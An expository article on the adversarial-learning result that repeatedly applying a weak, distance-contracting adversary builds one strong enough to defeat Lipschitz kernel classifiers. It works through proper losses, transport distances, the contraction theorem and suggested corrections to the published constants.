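# Building a strong adversary from a weak one in adversarial learning

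## The question: can a weak adversary be made strong?

In adversarial learning, an adversary alters the inputs that a classifier sees. Suppose someone has only a weak adversary, one that does little harm. Can they efficiently build from it an adversary as harmful as they like? Cranko, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *Monge blunts Bayes*, answered yes for kernel classifiers, provided that the weak adversary moves every two inputs closer together by at least a fixed fraction of the distance between them. Kernel classifiers apply a linear rule to a fixed set of features of the input. The strong adversary is the weak one applied many times in succession.

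Cranko, Menon and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in June 2018 as *Monge beats Bayes*. The final version followed in May 2019, and the six authors gave a talk on the work that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) under the title *Monge blunts Bayes*. The weak-to-strong result is the third of the paper's three contributions and is not mentioned in the published abstract. It relies on the account of harm developed in the other two.

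### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the smallest average loss, a loss being a number that penalises bad predictions. Classifiers trained this way can be fragile: a change to an image too small for a person to notice may flip the answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the remedy, adversarial training, as a min-max problem:

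min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its label, θ the classifier's parameters, S the set of allowed changes and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises a given classifier's loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change. For images, S is often a small box around the picture, within which each pixel may shift by up to a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget.

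The minimum is outside the maximum, so training already takes the attack into account, and any remaining loss is harm that training did not remove. This harm can be large. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 46% of the images correctly under an iterative attack with full access to the network.

Cranko and colleagues keep the min-max form and loosen the adversary. In place of a small shift δ they take a map a, which sends each input x to another input a(x), and they let the adversary draw this map from some set A. The adversarial loss of a set of classifiers H is then

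min over h in H of E[ max over a in A of ℓ(Y, h(a(X))) ]

where X is a random input and Y its label. Suppose the inputs are numbers. The map a(x) = x/2 + 1 moves every number halfway towards 2, so 0 goes to 1 and 5 goes to 3.5. Nothing in the definition limits the distance (100 goes to 51), and anyone who wants a perturbation budget has to build it into the choice of A.

Because the maximum is inside the average, an adversary with several maps in A can choose a different one for each example, knowing the label. The paper's guarantees do not use that freedom. They require a single map in A that does the harm when the adversary applies it to every input of both classes. In any case, the adversary cannot change the labels or how common each class is.

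### A loss, and a level of loss that counts as failure

Cranko and colleagues work with two classes, positive and negative, and classifiers whose output can be converted into a probability c that the input is positive. They require only that the loss be proper. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) defines a loss as proper if reporting the true probability minimises its expected value.

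The log loss is an example. It equals −ln c when the label is positive and −ln(1 − c) when it is negative. For inputs that are positive 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.50 for a report of 0.8, 0.69 for an underconfident 0.5, and 0.64 for an overconfident 0.95. Absolute error, which is the gap between c and the outcome (1 or 0), fails the test. Its average on the same inputs is 0.8(1 − c) + 0.2c, or 0.8 − 0.6c, which keeps falling until c reaches 1, so the best report under that loss is 1, which overstates the true 80%.

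Failure is defined relative to the blunt predictor, which gives both classes probability 1/2 on every input. Whatever the label, its log loss is ln 2, about 0.693, and its square loss is 1/4, where the square loss is (1 − c)² for a positive and c² for a negative. A set of adversaries ε-defeats a set of classifiers if the adversarial loss is at least (1 − ε) times the blunt predictor's loss. With the log loss and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.624. When the adversarial loss reaches this threshold, even the best classifier in the set, chosen to account for the adversary, has a loss at most 10% below the blunt predictor's.

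The fixed class proportions limit how much harm the adversary can do. If nine inputs in ten are positive, a learner that is allowed to predict a constant 0.9 has a loss of 0.325 without using the input. No map a can raise that loss, because a constant prediction does not depend on a. The blunt predictor is therefore a sensible model of total failure when the classes are about equally common, but with lopsided classes it can represent a worse failure than any adversary of this kind could cause. Cranko and colleagues describe the adversary's inability to change the proportions as a difficulty for it.

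### Kernel classifiers and the distance between classes

A kernel classifier uses a feature map Φ to map the input x into a feature space, then scores it with a weighted sum of the features, h(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩. The rule is linear in feature space but need not be in the original input. For example, if two positive examples lie at −2 and 2 on a line and a negative one lies at 0, no single cut-off separates the positives from the negative. With Φ(x) = (1, x, x²), however, the weights (−2, 0, 1) give the score x² − 2, which is positive at −2 and 2 and negative at 0.

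The kernel in the name is a function that computes the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) without writing out Φ, which may have infinitely many coordinates. The resulting scoring functions form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Under the log loss, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), converts a score v into a probability. A score of 0 therefore means a probability of 1/2, and the blunt predictor is the function that scores 0 everywhere.

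Since the classifier acts only on features, distance in feature space limits how differently it can treat two inputs. If their features nearly coincide, any classifier with moderate weights must give them nearly the same score. Distance between the raw inputs can be a poor guide to distance between their features. The earlier map, which moves each number halfway towards 2, halves the gap between any two numbers. It sends −1 and 1 to 0.5 and 1.5. Under Φ(x) = (1, x, x²), the original inputs are 2 apart in feature space, because their squares agree, while the mapped inputs are √5 apart, about 2.24. An adversary can therefore move all the inputs closer together and still move some of their features further apart.

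Cranko and colleagues measure how far apart the two classes are as wholes with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance needed to carry one class onto the other. Suppose the positives are at 0 and 4 and the negatives at 1 and 5, with ordinary distance on the line. Carrying 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 moves the points an average distance of 1, while carrying 0 to 5 and 4 to 1 moves them an average of 4. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 1. The halfway map moves the positives to 1 and 3 and the negatives to 1.5 and 3.5, which reduces the distance to 0.5.

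In feature space the same quantity is

W = inf over μ of ∫ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ dμ(x, x′)

where μ ranges over the transport plans, that is, all the ways of matching the mass of the positive class to the mass of the negative class. This W is the class distance. When it reaches zero the two classes occupy feature space in exactly the same way, and a classifier that works from the features has nothing left with which to tell them apart. (The Monge of the two titles is Gaspard Monge, the French mathematician who posed the problem of moving earth at least cost in the eighteenth century.)

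### The model: boosting in supervised learning

The idea of building something strong out of something weak comes from boosting, a family of supervised learning methods that involve no adversary. Kearns and Valiant asked whether a learning algorithm that does slightly better than chance can always yield one that is as accurate as desired, and Schapire showed in 1990 that it can, as *Boosting, Voting Classifiers and Randomized Sample Compression Schemes* (2024) recounts. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) points out that this result spares people from having to design an accurate algorithm directly. If the answer had been no, high accuracy would have been impossible for some learning problems.

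*Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) defines a weak learner with advantage γ as an algorithm that, given enough samples, beats random guessing by γ. A strong learner is one that, given enough samples, reaches any accuracy short of 100%, with any confidence short of 100%.

Voting can turn weak classifiers into a strong one. If three classifiers are each wrong on a different third of the data, a majority vote among them is right everywhere, because no example has more than one vote against it. The hard part is getting classifiers that make their errors on different examples. Calling the same weak learner again on the same data might return the same classifier, and a vote among copies is no better than one copy. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, therefore reweights the examples between rounds so that those misclassified so far count for more. As *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak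 to Strong Learner* (2023) describes it, each round calls the weak learner on the current weighting and obtains a classifier that beats chance on that weighting. The final classifier takes a weighted vote among these classifiers. This depends on the weak learner keeping its small edge over chance on every weighting that may come up, including the difficult ones in late rounds.

### What the analogy needs

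Cranko and colleagues draw the parallel with boosting themselves and, in their conclusion, call their theorem a "negative boosting result", negative because the gain goes to the adversary. The parallel is loose until "weak", "strong", "black-box" and "efficient" are defined for adversaries. The mechanism also differs. Boosting combines weak learners by a vote, and it is hard to say what a vote among several altered versions of an image would be. Adversaries can instead be composed, because the output of a is also a valid input to a.

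"Weak" is the hardest term to define. The paper starts with a loose definition, in which a set of adversaries is weak if its maps reduce the class distance only to some large value, too large to defeat the learner. Applying such an adversary a second time may achieve nothing more, because the first call changes the data and a guarantee about the original data need not hold for the altered data. Boosting handles the same problem by requiring an edge on every reweighting. The theorem for adversaries requires that one call shrink the feature-space distance between any two inputs by at least a fraction η, the contraction rate. The adversary is weak in the sense that η can be tiny. But the requirement covers every pair of inputs, so it is much stronger than "does little harm", and how widely the result applies depends on how many adversaries of practical interest satisfy it.

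"Strong" means that the builder can choose any positive target, however small, and assemble an adversary that brings the class distance down to it. If the classes are balanced and the loss is one such as the log loss, the builder can also ε-defeat the kernel classifiers for any ε above zero, as long as the size of their weights has a common limit.

Repetition requires only black-box access to the weak adversary, which is the ability to submit inputs and read outputs without seeing how it works. However, this access is not enough to prove contraction. A builder who tests pairs of inputs may find one whose distance fails to shrink, which disproves contraction, but no finite number of successful tests on a continuous range of inputs proves that the distance shrinks for every pair. The builder therefore has to assume contraction or know it from another source.

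Cranko and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of calls, which for a fixed η grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the starting class distance and the target. This measure doesn't include how far each input moves along the way, which may well be what matters to an attacker who has to stay unnoticed.

### Which black box

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) studies a related question, boosting on the defender's side. It starts with learners that are accurate on natural data but robust on only a fraction of it, and combines them into more robust ones. Cranko and colleagues start with a weak adversary instead of a weak learner.

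The other is the query attack, in which "black box" refers to the classifier. Mądry and colleagues describe attackers who can only evaluate a network on inputs of their choosing. They don't have the gradient, which shows which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest. These attackers search for inputs that a finished classifier gets wrong, and retraining the classifier on those inputs may repair some of the damage. In the weak-to-strong question, the classifier need not exist yet. In their toy experiment, Cranko and colleagues compute the adversary first and then fit the classifier to the altered data. They claim that after enough repetitions, no classifier in the whole family does appreciably better than the blunt predictor on the altered inputs, even if the learner trains on them.

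The builder also needs some knowledge of the learner. Submitting inputs to the weak adversary requires none, but the contraction has to hold in the learner's feature space, and an adversary that contracts distances under one feature map may stretch some of them under another. In the experiment, Cranko and colleagues therefore assume that the adversary knows at least how the learner measures distance between inputs.

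## Why bringing the two classes together defeats a learner

If an adversary brings the positives and negatives close together, a classifier whose score changes slowly with the input has to score the two classes almost alike. A score that lowers the loss on one class then raises it on the other. Cranko and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

A set of adversaries A ε-defeats a set of classifiers H when the adversarial loss is at least (1 − ε)ℓ°, where ℓ° is the blunt predictor's loss. At ε = 0, the best classifier in H does no better than the blunt predictor. The adversarial loss averages over the true distribution of examples, not a training sample, and takes the minimum over every classifier in H. The definition therefore assumes unlimited data and computing time, so a better training algorithm cannot help a defeated learner. The blunt predictor need not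 belong to H, since it is used only for comparison.

### The bound for the log loss

Suppose the two classes are equally common, with labels y = 1 for positives and y = −1 for negatives. When the sigmoid converts a score v into a probability, the log loss is ln(1 + exp(−yv)).

Letting the adversary choose a different map for each example complicates the analysis, so we fix one map a in A and apply it to every example. A classifier's loss under this map is at most its loss under the worst map for each example, so any lower bound for the fixed map is also a lower bound for the adversarial loss. We need only this inequality. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2021) proves the stronger result that a related game has an equilibrium in Euclidean space, so neither player gains by moving second. In that game, the adversary may replace each class's distribution with any other within a set Wasserstein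 distance.

The next step replaces the loss by a straight line. The curve ln(1 + exp(−z)) is convex, and at z = 0 it has height ln 2 and slope −1/2. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so

ln(1 + exp(−yv)) ≥ ln 2 − yv/2

A score of size v therefore lowers the classifier's loss by at most v/2 when its sign is right and raises the loss by at least v/2 when its sign is wrong. At v = 1, the loss falls by 0.380 if the sign is right and rises by 0.620 if it is wrong.

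Now average over the examples. Let P be the distribution of the positive inputs and N that of the negative ones. Half the examples have y = 1 and half have y = −1, which contributes a second factor of 1/2:

E[ℓ(Y, h(a(X)))] ≥ ln 2 − ¼ · ( E_P[h(a(X))] − E_N[h(a(X))] )

The bracket is the gap between the average scores of the altered positives and the altered negatives. A learner needs a large gap to reach a low loss. Let G(a) be the largest gap that any classifier in H achieves after the adversary applies a. Then every classifier in H has a loss of at least ln 2 − G(a)/4.

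It remains to connect the score gap with distance. A classifier is L-Lipschitz if its score changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Kernel classifiers whose weight vectors have length at most R satisfy this in feature space with L = R, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Take any transport plan between the two classes. The gap between the two average scores equals the average, over the matched pairs (x, x′), of h(a(x)) − h(a(x′)), and each of these differences is at most L times the distance between a(x) and a(x′). Choosing the cheapest plan gives G(a) ≤ Lδ, where δ is the class distance after the adversary has acted. Hence

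adversarial loss ≥ ln 2 − Lδ/4

The right-hand side equals (1 − ε) ln 2 when δ = 4ε ln 2 / L, or about 2.77ε/L, so any class distance at or below that value ε-defeats the learner. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.277.

The bound is easy to test when every positive is at δ/2 on a line and every negative is at −δ/2. With L = 1, the best classifier is h(x) = x, because a steeper slope would exceed the limit and a shallower one would bring the outputs for the two classes closer together.

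| Class distance δ | Guaranteed loss | Loss of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.576 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.127 |

The guarantee is nearly exact for small distances, but the tangent falls well below the curve for large ones. Past δ = 2.77 the guarantee is negative, which makes it uninformative because the loss is never negative.

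An adversary can ε-defeat a learner by raising its loss without causing any errors. In this example, the classifier h(x) = x gets every label right in every row of the table, because positives always score above zero and negatives below. Its loss is still high at δ = 0.1 because it assigns a probability of only 51% to the correct class.

### Other losses, and an adversary that does not know the loss

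The argument used the log loss only in the tangent step, and a similar step works for other proper losses. Let B(c) be the smallest average loss achievable on inputs that are positive with probability c. For the log loss, B(c) is the Shannon entropy, −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c), and for the square loss it is c(1 − c). In both cases, B(1/2) is the blunt predictor's loss ℓ°.

A link is the rule that turns a probability into a score. Every differentiable proper loss has a canonical link, v = −B′(c), which for the log loss is ln(c/(1 − c)), the inverse of the sigmoid, and for the square loss is 2c − 1. With this link the loss on a score v takes a common form: F(v) − v for a positive and F(v) for a negative, where

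F(v) = max over c of [ cv + B(c) ]

Taking c = 1/2 in the maximum shows that F(v) is at least v/2 + ℓ°. The loss is then at least ℓ° − v/2 on a positive example and ℓ° + v/2 on a negative one. These are the same two lines as before, with ℓ° in place of ln 2. For the square loss, ℓ° is 1/4 and the loss on a positive example is (1 − v)²/4 = 1/4 − v/2 + v²/4, which exceeds the line 1/4 − v/2 by v²/4.

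The general theorem of Cranko and colleagues covers any proper loss and any share π of positives:

adversarial loss ≥ ℓ° − ½ · min over a in A of β(a)

β(a) = max over h in H of { π · E_P[g(h(a(X)))] − (1 − π) · E_N[g(h(a(X)))] } + 2γ_hard

Here g converts the learner's score to the canonical scale, so it changes nothing when the link is already canonical. The constant γ_hard is the average loss of a prediction that is always certain and correct, which is zero for the log loss and the square loss. If A contains a map with β(a) ≤ 2εℓ°, then A ε-defeats H. For balanced classes and the log loss, β(a) is half the score gap, which recovers ln 2 − G(a)/4. The paper's abstract calls β a measure of "harmfulness", although a smaller value means a more harmful adversary.

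When the link is canonical, the maximum in β(a) does not depend on the loss. Ranking two adversaries by their score gaps gives the same order whether the learner minimises the log loss, the square loss or another canonical proper loss. An adversary can therefore search for its best map without knowing which of these the learner uses. It needs the loss only to judge whether that map is good enough, and when γ_hard is zero, the single number ℓ° is enough for this.

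Suppose the adversary knows only that the learner will use either the log loss or the square loss, each with its canonical link. To force a loss within 10% of the blunt predictor's when L = 1, it needs a class distance of at most 0.277 against the log loss, where ℓ° is 0.693, and at most 0.1 against the square loss, where ℓ° is 0.25, so a map that reaches 0.1 defeats both. Cranko and colleagues state this result for any set of canonical losses that treat the two classes symmetrically. The lowest ℓ° in the set determines the class distance the adversary must reach. A learner gains nothing by tuning its loss during training, as long as the loss stays in the set.

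With other links, bringing the two classes together still works, and the only extra thing the adversary needs to know is how steep g can be. For example, if a learner combines the square loss with a sigmoid, then g(v) = 2σ(v) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid. Because g flattens large scores, a map that minimises the gap in raw scores need not minimise the gap in flattened ones. But the slope of g is never more than 1/2, so the flattened gap is at most Lδ/2 and the adversarial loss is at least 1/4 − Lδ/8.

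### How the learner's classifiers determine the relevant distance

The score gap G(a) belongs to a family of distances between probability distributions that statisticians call integral probability metrics. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, define the metric for a class of functions 𝓕 as the largest difference that a function in 𝓕 can produce between its averages under the two distributions:

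sup over f in 𝓕 of | E_P[f(X)] − E_N[f(X)] |

If H contains −h whenever it contains h, the score gap equals this metric for the class H, computed on the altered inputs. The classifiers available to the learner therefore determine which distance the adversary has to shrink. Functions with values between −1 and 1 give the total variation distance, 1-Lipschitz functions give the 1-Wasserstein distance, and kernel functions with weight vectors of length at most 1 give the maximum mean discrepancy.

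Sriperumbudur and colleagues also show that the metric equals the negative of the smallest expected loss in a classification problem whose loss is linear in the score. This explains the role of the tangent above. Replacing the log loss with its tangent makes the learner's problem linear, so the score gap measures exactly how well the learner can do instead of only bounding it.

Bringing the two classes together works only against a learner whose function class limits how fast its scores can change, such as a kernel classifier with a limit on the length of its weight vector. The two points at δ/2 and −δ/2 have a Wasserstein distance of δ, which goes to zero as they approach each other. But their total variation distance stays at its maximum until they coincide, because a function that may jump can score one point 1 and the other −1 however close they are.

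For kernel classifiers the score gap has an explicit formula. The average score of the altered positives is ⟨w, m_P⟩, where m_P is the average of their feature vectors Φ(a(x)), and likewise for the negatives. The gap is therefore ⟨w, m_P − m_N⟩. Among weight vectors of length at most R, the one that points along m_P − m_N makes it largest, so

G(a) = R · ‖m_P − m_N‖

The length on the right is the maximum mean discrepancy between the altered classes, so an adversary facing a kernel classifier only has to make the classes' average features agree, even if the classes still differ in other respects. Cranko and colleagues use R = 1.

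In this example, the features are Φ(x) = (1, x, x²), the positives are split evenly between −2 and 2, and the negatives are at 0. The average features are (1, 0, 4) for the positives and (1, 0, 0) for the negatives, so the discrepancy is 4. With R = 1, the guaranteed log loss is ln 2 − 1, which is negative, so the guarantee is vacuous. If the adversary divides every input by 4, the positives move to −1/2 and 1/2, their average features become (1, 0, 1/4), and the discrepancy falls to 1/4. The guaranteed loss rises to 0.631, about 9% below the blunt predictor's.

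The class distance gives a weaker guarantee on the same data. After the division, each positive is 0.559 from the negatives in feature space, so the class distance is 0.559 and the guaranteed loss is only 0.553, about 20% below the blunt predictor's loss. The discrepancy is never larger than the class distance because it uses an average of vectors, in which opposite differences between features can cancel, as the positive and negative values of x did here. The class distance averages the lengths of those differences, which cannot cancel.

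An adversary can estimate both quantities from samples. According to Sriperumbudur and colleagues, the estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy has a closed form, while the Wasserstein distance requires solving a linear program, and both estimates converge to the true value as the sample grows. The closed form uses only kernel values, because the squared length of m_P − m_N equals the average kernel value between two positives, plus the average between two negatives, minus twice the average between a positive and a negative. An adversary that knows the learner's kernel can therefore measure its progress without computing the features.

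### Monge efficiency

The maximum mean discrepancy gives the sharper guarantee for kernels, but the class distance suits the weak-to-strong question better. If a map shrinks the distance between every pair of inputs, it also shrinks the average distance under every transport plan, and this makes repeated applications easy to follow. Cranko and colleagues accordingly define the strength of a set of adversaries by transport. For a cost c(x, x′), let

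C(a) = inf over μ of ∫ c(a(x), a(x′)) dμ(x, x′)

where μ ranges over the transport plans between the original classes. The set A is δ-Monge efficient if it contains a map a with C(a) ≤ δ. It is strongly Monge efficient if this holds for every positive δ, however small. With distance in feature space as the cost, C(a) is the class distance after the adversary has applied a.

An adversary that leaves every input unchanged already achieves a δ equal to the starting class distance W, so an adversary accomplishes something only if its δ is below W. The definition does not penalize moving the inputs, so a map that sends every input to one fixed point has C(a) = 0 and counts as perfectly efficient, even if it replaces every photograph with the same grey square.

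The derivation for the log loss included the easy half of Kantorovich duality, which is that the score gap of an L-Lipschitz classifier cannot exceed L times the cost of any transport plan. The other half is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. As Sriperumbudur and colleagues recount, it states that on a separable metric space, the largest gap among all 1-Lipschitz functions equals the Wasserstein distance. If the learner may use every L-Lipschitz function, its largest score gap is therefore exactly Lδ, and passing from scores to distances loses nothing. The previous example lost something because kernel classifiers form a smaller set.

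For balanced classes, a canonical loss with γ_hard = 0 and L-Lipschitz classifiers, the resulting condition is that A ε-defeats H if A is δ-Monge efficient for some

δ ≤ 4εℓ°/L

With unequal proportions a similar theorem holds, but its cost c can't in general be a distance.

The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant L only through its product with δ, so a learner that doubles L forces the adversary to halve the class distance to get the same guarantee. The usual reason for limiting L is to ensure that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the score. Cranko and colleagues describe Lipschitz classifiers in their abstract as a popular approach in adversarial training. A low limit protects such a classifier from small perturbations, but it also makes the classifier easier to defeat once an adversary has brought the classes together, because the classifier is less able to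 turn the remaining difference into a confident prediction. Sriperumbudur and colleagues find the same relation in ordinary classification, where the closer two classes lie, the less smooth the classifier that separates them must be.

### A factor of two in the published constant

The preprint of Cranko and colleagues states a looser condition. For balanced classes and a canonical loss, its theorem assumes that ½h(x) − ½h(x′) ≤ K · c(x, x′), which amounts to a Lipschitz constant of L = 2K, and then requires

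δ ≤ (4εℓ° − 2γ_hard)/K

The paper's own definitions appear to give (2εℓ° − 2γ_hard)/K instead. By definition, β(a) is 2γ_hard plus the maximum over classifiers, and the Lipschitz assumption bounds that maximum by Kδ. Requiring 2γ_hard + Kδ ≤ 2εℓ° gives the smaller value. The proof in the appendix expands β(a) as γ_hard plus half the maximum, which is half the defined value.

The following example, which is not in the paper, shows that the printed theorem fails for the log loss. Let K = 1 and ε = 0.01, so that δ = 0.0277 satisfies the printed condition. Put the positives at δ/2 and the negatives at −δ/2, and let A contain only the identity map. This set is δ-Monge efficient, so by the printed theorem the adversarial loss is at least 0.99 ln 2, or 0.6862. The learner may use any classifier with slope up to 2. The classifier h(x) = 2x gives the positives a score of 0.0277 and the negatives a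 score of −0.0277, and its loss is 0.6794, which is below the theorem's lower bound.

With the smaller value, δ = 0.0139, the same classifier has a loss of 0.68624, just above the threshold of 0.68622, so the guarantee holds. A companion result in the same preprint, for losses with other links, also supports the correction. It gives 2εℓ°/K for a canonical loss with γ_hard = 0 and L = 2K.

The error does not affect the main idea. An adversary that meets the printed condition for ε achieves 2ε-defeat, and since ε is arbitrary, an adversary that can reach any class distance can still defeat the learner to any degree. To achieve ε-defeat, it must aim for half the printed distance, which for the log loss is δ = 4ε ln 2 / L.

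### Defeat when the classes stay far apart

A small class distance is enough to defeat a learner, but an adversary that fails to bring the classes together may still defeat it. A large δ is therefore no evidence that a learner is safe.

A learner may be unable to exploit the difference between the classes even before an adversary acts. Suppose the positives lie at −1 and 1 in equal numbers, the negatives lie at 0, and the learner can use only straight lines, h(x) = wx + b. The average score is then b for both classes, so the score gap is zero for every w, and by the tangent bound the loss is at least ln 2 (about 0.693). The distance-based bound is weaker here. The class distance is 1, so for slopes up to 1 it guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.443.

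The tangent bound also becomes looser as scores grow, as the last rows of the table showed. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) instead derives sharp lower bounds for cross-entropy, which is the log loss extended to many classes, and for the quadratic loss. Those bounds are learner-agnostic, meaning they hold for every possible classifier. The bound of Cranko and colleagues is cruder, but it uses the learner's limited slope, which a learner-agnostic bound by definition cannot do.

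The remaining gap comes from the first step of the derivation, which restricted the adversary to one map. Suppose the positives lie at 1 and the negatives at −1, and A contains two maps, one that moves every input 1 to the left and one that moves every input 1 to the right. Neither map changes the distance between the classes, so A is not δ-Monge efficient for any δ below 2. But an adversary that knows the labels can move the positives left and the negatives right, so that both classes land on 0. Every classifier then gives all the inputs the same score, and the adversarial loss is ln 2. The attackers in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues also choose a separate change for each image. Monge efficiency can therefore badly understate what such attackers do, even with a small set of maps.

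## Applying the weak adversary repeatedly: the contraction theorem

A kernel classifier with limited weights fails once an adversary makes the class distance W small enough. One call to a weak adversary leaves W too large. But if every call removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, repeated calls shrink W geometrically towards zero.

### The assumption and the theorem

Cranko and colleagues call a map a η-contractive for the feature map Φ if there is a fixed η > 0 such that, for all inputs x and x′,

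‖Φ(a(x)) − Φ(a(x′))‖ ≤ (1 − η) · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖

With η = 0.1, two inputs that start 5 apart in feature space are at most 4.5 apart after one call, and two that start 0.02 apart are at most 0.018 apart. The map shrinks every distance by at least the fraction η. At η = 1, a single call gives every input the same features.

A set of adversaries A is η-contractive if it contains at least one such map, whatever the other maps do. The set A^J consists of the maps that apply one member of A J times in succession. The paper's Theorem 12 then has two parts. The first is that A is δ-Monge efficient for δ = (1 − η)W, where W is the class distance before the adversary acts. The second is that, for every positive δ, A^J is δ-Monge efficient when

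J ≥ (1/η) · ln(W/δ)

With η = 0.001, the first part guarantees an improvement of only 0.1% over doing nothing, but the second part uses the same map to guarantee any improvement the builder wants.

The theorem concerns only distances, not the loss or the class proportions. To conclude from a small class distance that the loss is high, the builder still needs the earlier bound and its limit on the classifier's weights. The theorem also requires W to be finite. This always holds for the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), because no two inputs are more than √2 apart in feature space. With this kernel, a builder who can't estimate W can use √2 instead and get a number of calls that is certainly large enough.

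### The proof

Let a be the contractive map and a^J the map that applies it J times. By definition, the class distance after J calls is

C(a^J) = inf over μ of ∫ ‖Φ(a^J(x)) − Φ(a^J(x′))‖ dμ(x, x′)

The transport plans μ match the original positives x with the original negatives x′, and this matching can stay the same no matter how many times the adversary acts.

The last of the J calls receives the two points a^(J−1)(x) and a^(J−1)(x′). The contraction property covers every pair of inputs, including this one, so

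‖Φ(a^J(x)) − Φ(a^J(x′))‖ ≤ (1 − η) · ‖Φ(a^(J−1)(x)) − Φ(a^(J−1)(x′))‖

Averaging over the matched pairs of any plan preserves the inequality. Since it holds for every plan, it also holds for the infimum over plans, which gives C(a^J) ≤ (1 − η) · C(a^(J−1)). The same step applies to the call before that, and so on back to the original data:

C(a^J) ≤ (1 − η)^J · W

Setting J = 1 proves the first part of the theorem. For the second part, the builder needs (1 − η)^J · W ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and solving for J gives

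J ≥ ln(W/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

This is the exact count that the geometric bound requires. The theorem's simpler formula replaces the denominator ln(1/(1 − η)) with η. Since ln(1/(1 − η)) = η + η²/2 + η³/3 + … and every term is positive, η is the smaller number, and the replacement can only raise the count. Any J that satisfies the simpler formula therefore satisfies the exact one.

The appendix of the preprint prints a different inequality at this point, ln(1/(1 − η)) ≤ 1/η. This is false for every η above about 0.74. At η = 0.9, for example, the left side is 2.30 and the right side is 1.11. For smaller η it is true but doesn't help, because it gives a lower bound on the exact count and the proof needs an upper bound. The intended inequality was presumably 1/ln(1/(1 − η)) ≤ 1/η, which is correct and completes the proof of the theorem as printed.

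The simplification barely changes the number of calls when η is small. To shrink the class distance a thousandfold at η = 0.01, the exact formula gives 688 calls and the simple one gives 691. At η = 0.9, the exact formula gives 3 calls and the simple one gives 8.

The theorem assumes more than the argument uses, which is only that the map contracts the matched pairs of a single plan at the places they pass through. The map can also change between rounds. If the map in round j shrinks every pair by at least a fraction η_j, the class distance after J rounds is at most W · (1 − η_1) · … · (1 − η_J). But within a round, both members of a matched pair must go through the same map, because an adversary that picks a new contraction at random for each input could send two nearby inputs to distant places.

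The construction does not use labels either. The repeated map brings any two groups of inputs together, so one boosted adversary can serve against every two-class problem on the same inputs. If D is the largest feature-space distance between any two inputs, no class distance can exceed D, so J ≥ (1/η) · ln(D/δ) calls are enough for all of these problems.

### From a target loss to a number of calls

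Take the log loss, balanced classes and kernel classifiers with Lipschitz constant L = 4, and suppose the builder wants ε = 0.1, a loss within 10% of the blunt predictor's. The earlier condition δ ≤ 4ε ln 2 / L requires a class distance of at most

δ = 4 · 0.1 · 0.693 / 4 = 0.069

Suppose the classes start at W = 1 and the weak adversary has η = 0.1. Then ln(W/δ) is 2.669 and ln(1/0.9) is 0.1054, a ratio of 25.3, so 26 repetitions suffice. The simple formula gives 2.669/0.1 = 26.7, which rounds up to 27 repetitions. 26 is the minimum because 0.9^26 = 0.0646 is below the target δ, while 0.9^25 = 0.0718 is still above it.

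A simple example shows what the learner loses as the weak adversary is applied repeatedly. Every positive starts at 1/2 on a line and every negative at −1/2, and each application multiplies every input by 0.9. The best classifier with slope at most 4 is h(x) = 4x at every step.

| Repetitions | Class distance | Guaranteed loss | Loss of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.127 |
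| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.037 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.344 | 0.404 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.572 | 0.579 |
| 26 | 0.065 | 0.629 | 0.631 |

The target loss is 0.9 · ln 2, about 0.624. A single call raises the learner's loss only from 0.127 to 0.153, and the guarantee is vacuous until the fourth call. In this example the 25th call already raises the loss just above the target, because the true loss curve lies slightly above the tangent that the guarantee uses.

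The learner can't respond with a steeper slope, since L = 4 is the steepest allowed. Without that limit, it could multiply its weights by 1/0.9 after every call and keep its loss at 0.127 forever.

### What Banach's theorem adds

Theorem 12 describes the distance between inputs but not where the inputs go. Banach's fixed-point theorem fills this gap. It states that a contraction of a complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, a point x* with a(x*) = x*, and that applying the contraction repeatedly from any starting point converges to x*. Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* traces the result to Stefan Banach's 1920 doctoral thesis, published in 1922.

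The proof tracks one input through repeated calls. If the first call moves the input a distance m, the second moves it at most (1 − η)m, because the contraction multiplies the distance between the input and its first image by at most 1 − η. The third call moves it at most (1 − η)²m, and so on. These distances are bounded by the terms of a convergent geometric series, so the successive outputs get arbitrarily close to one another. In a complete space, every such sequence has a limit in the space, and because a contraction is continuous, another call leaves that limit unchanged. There can't be two different fixed points, because the map would have to shrink the distance between them while keeping both in place.

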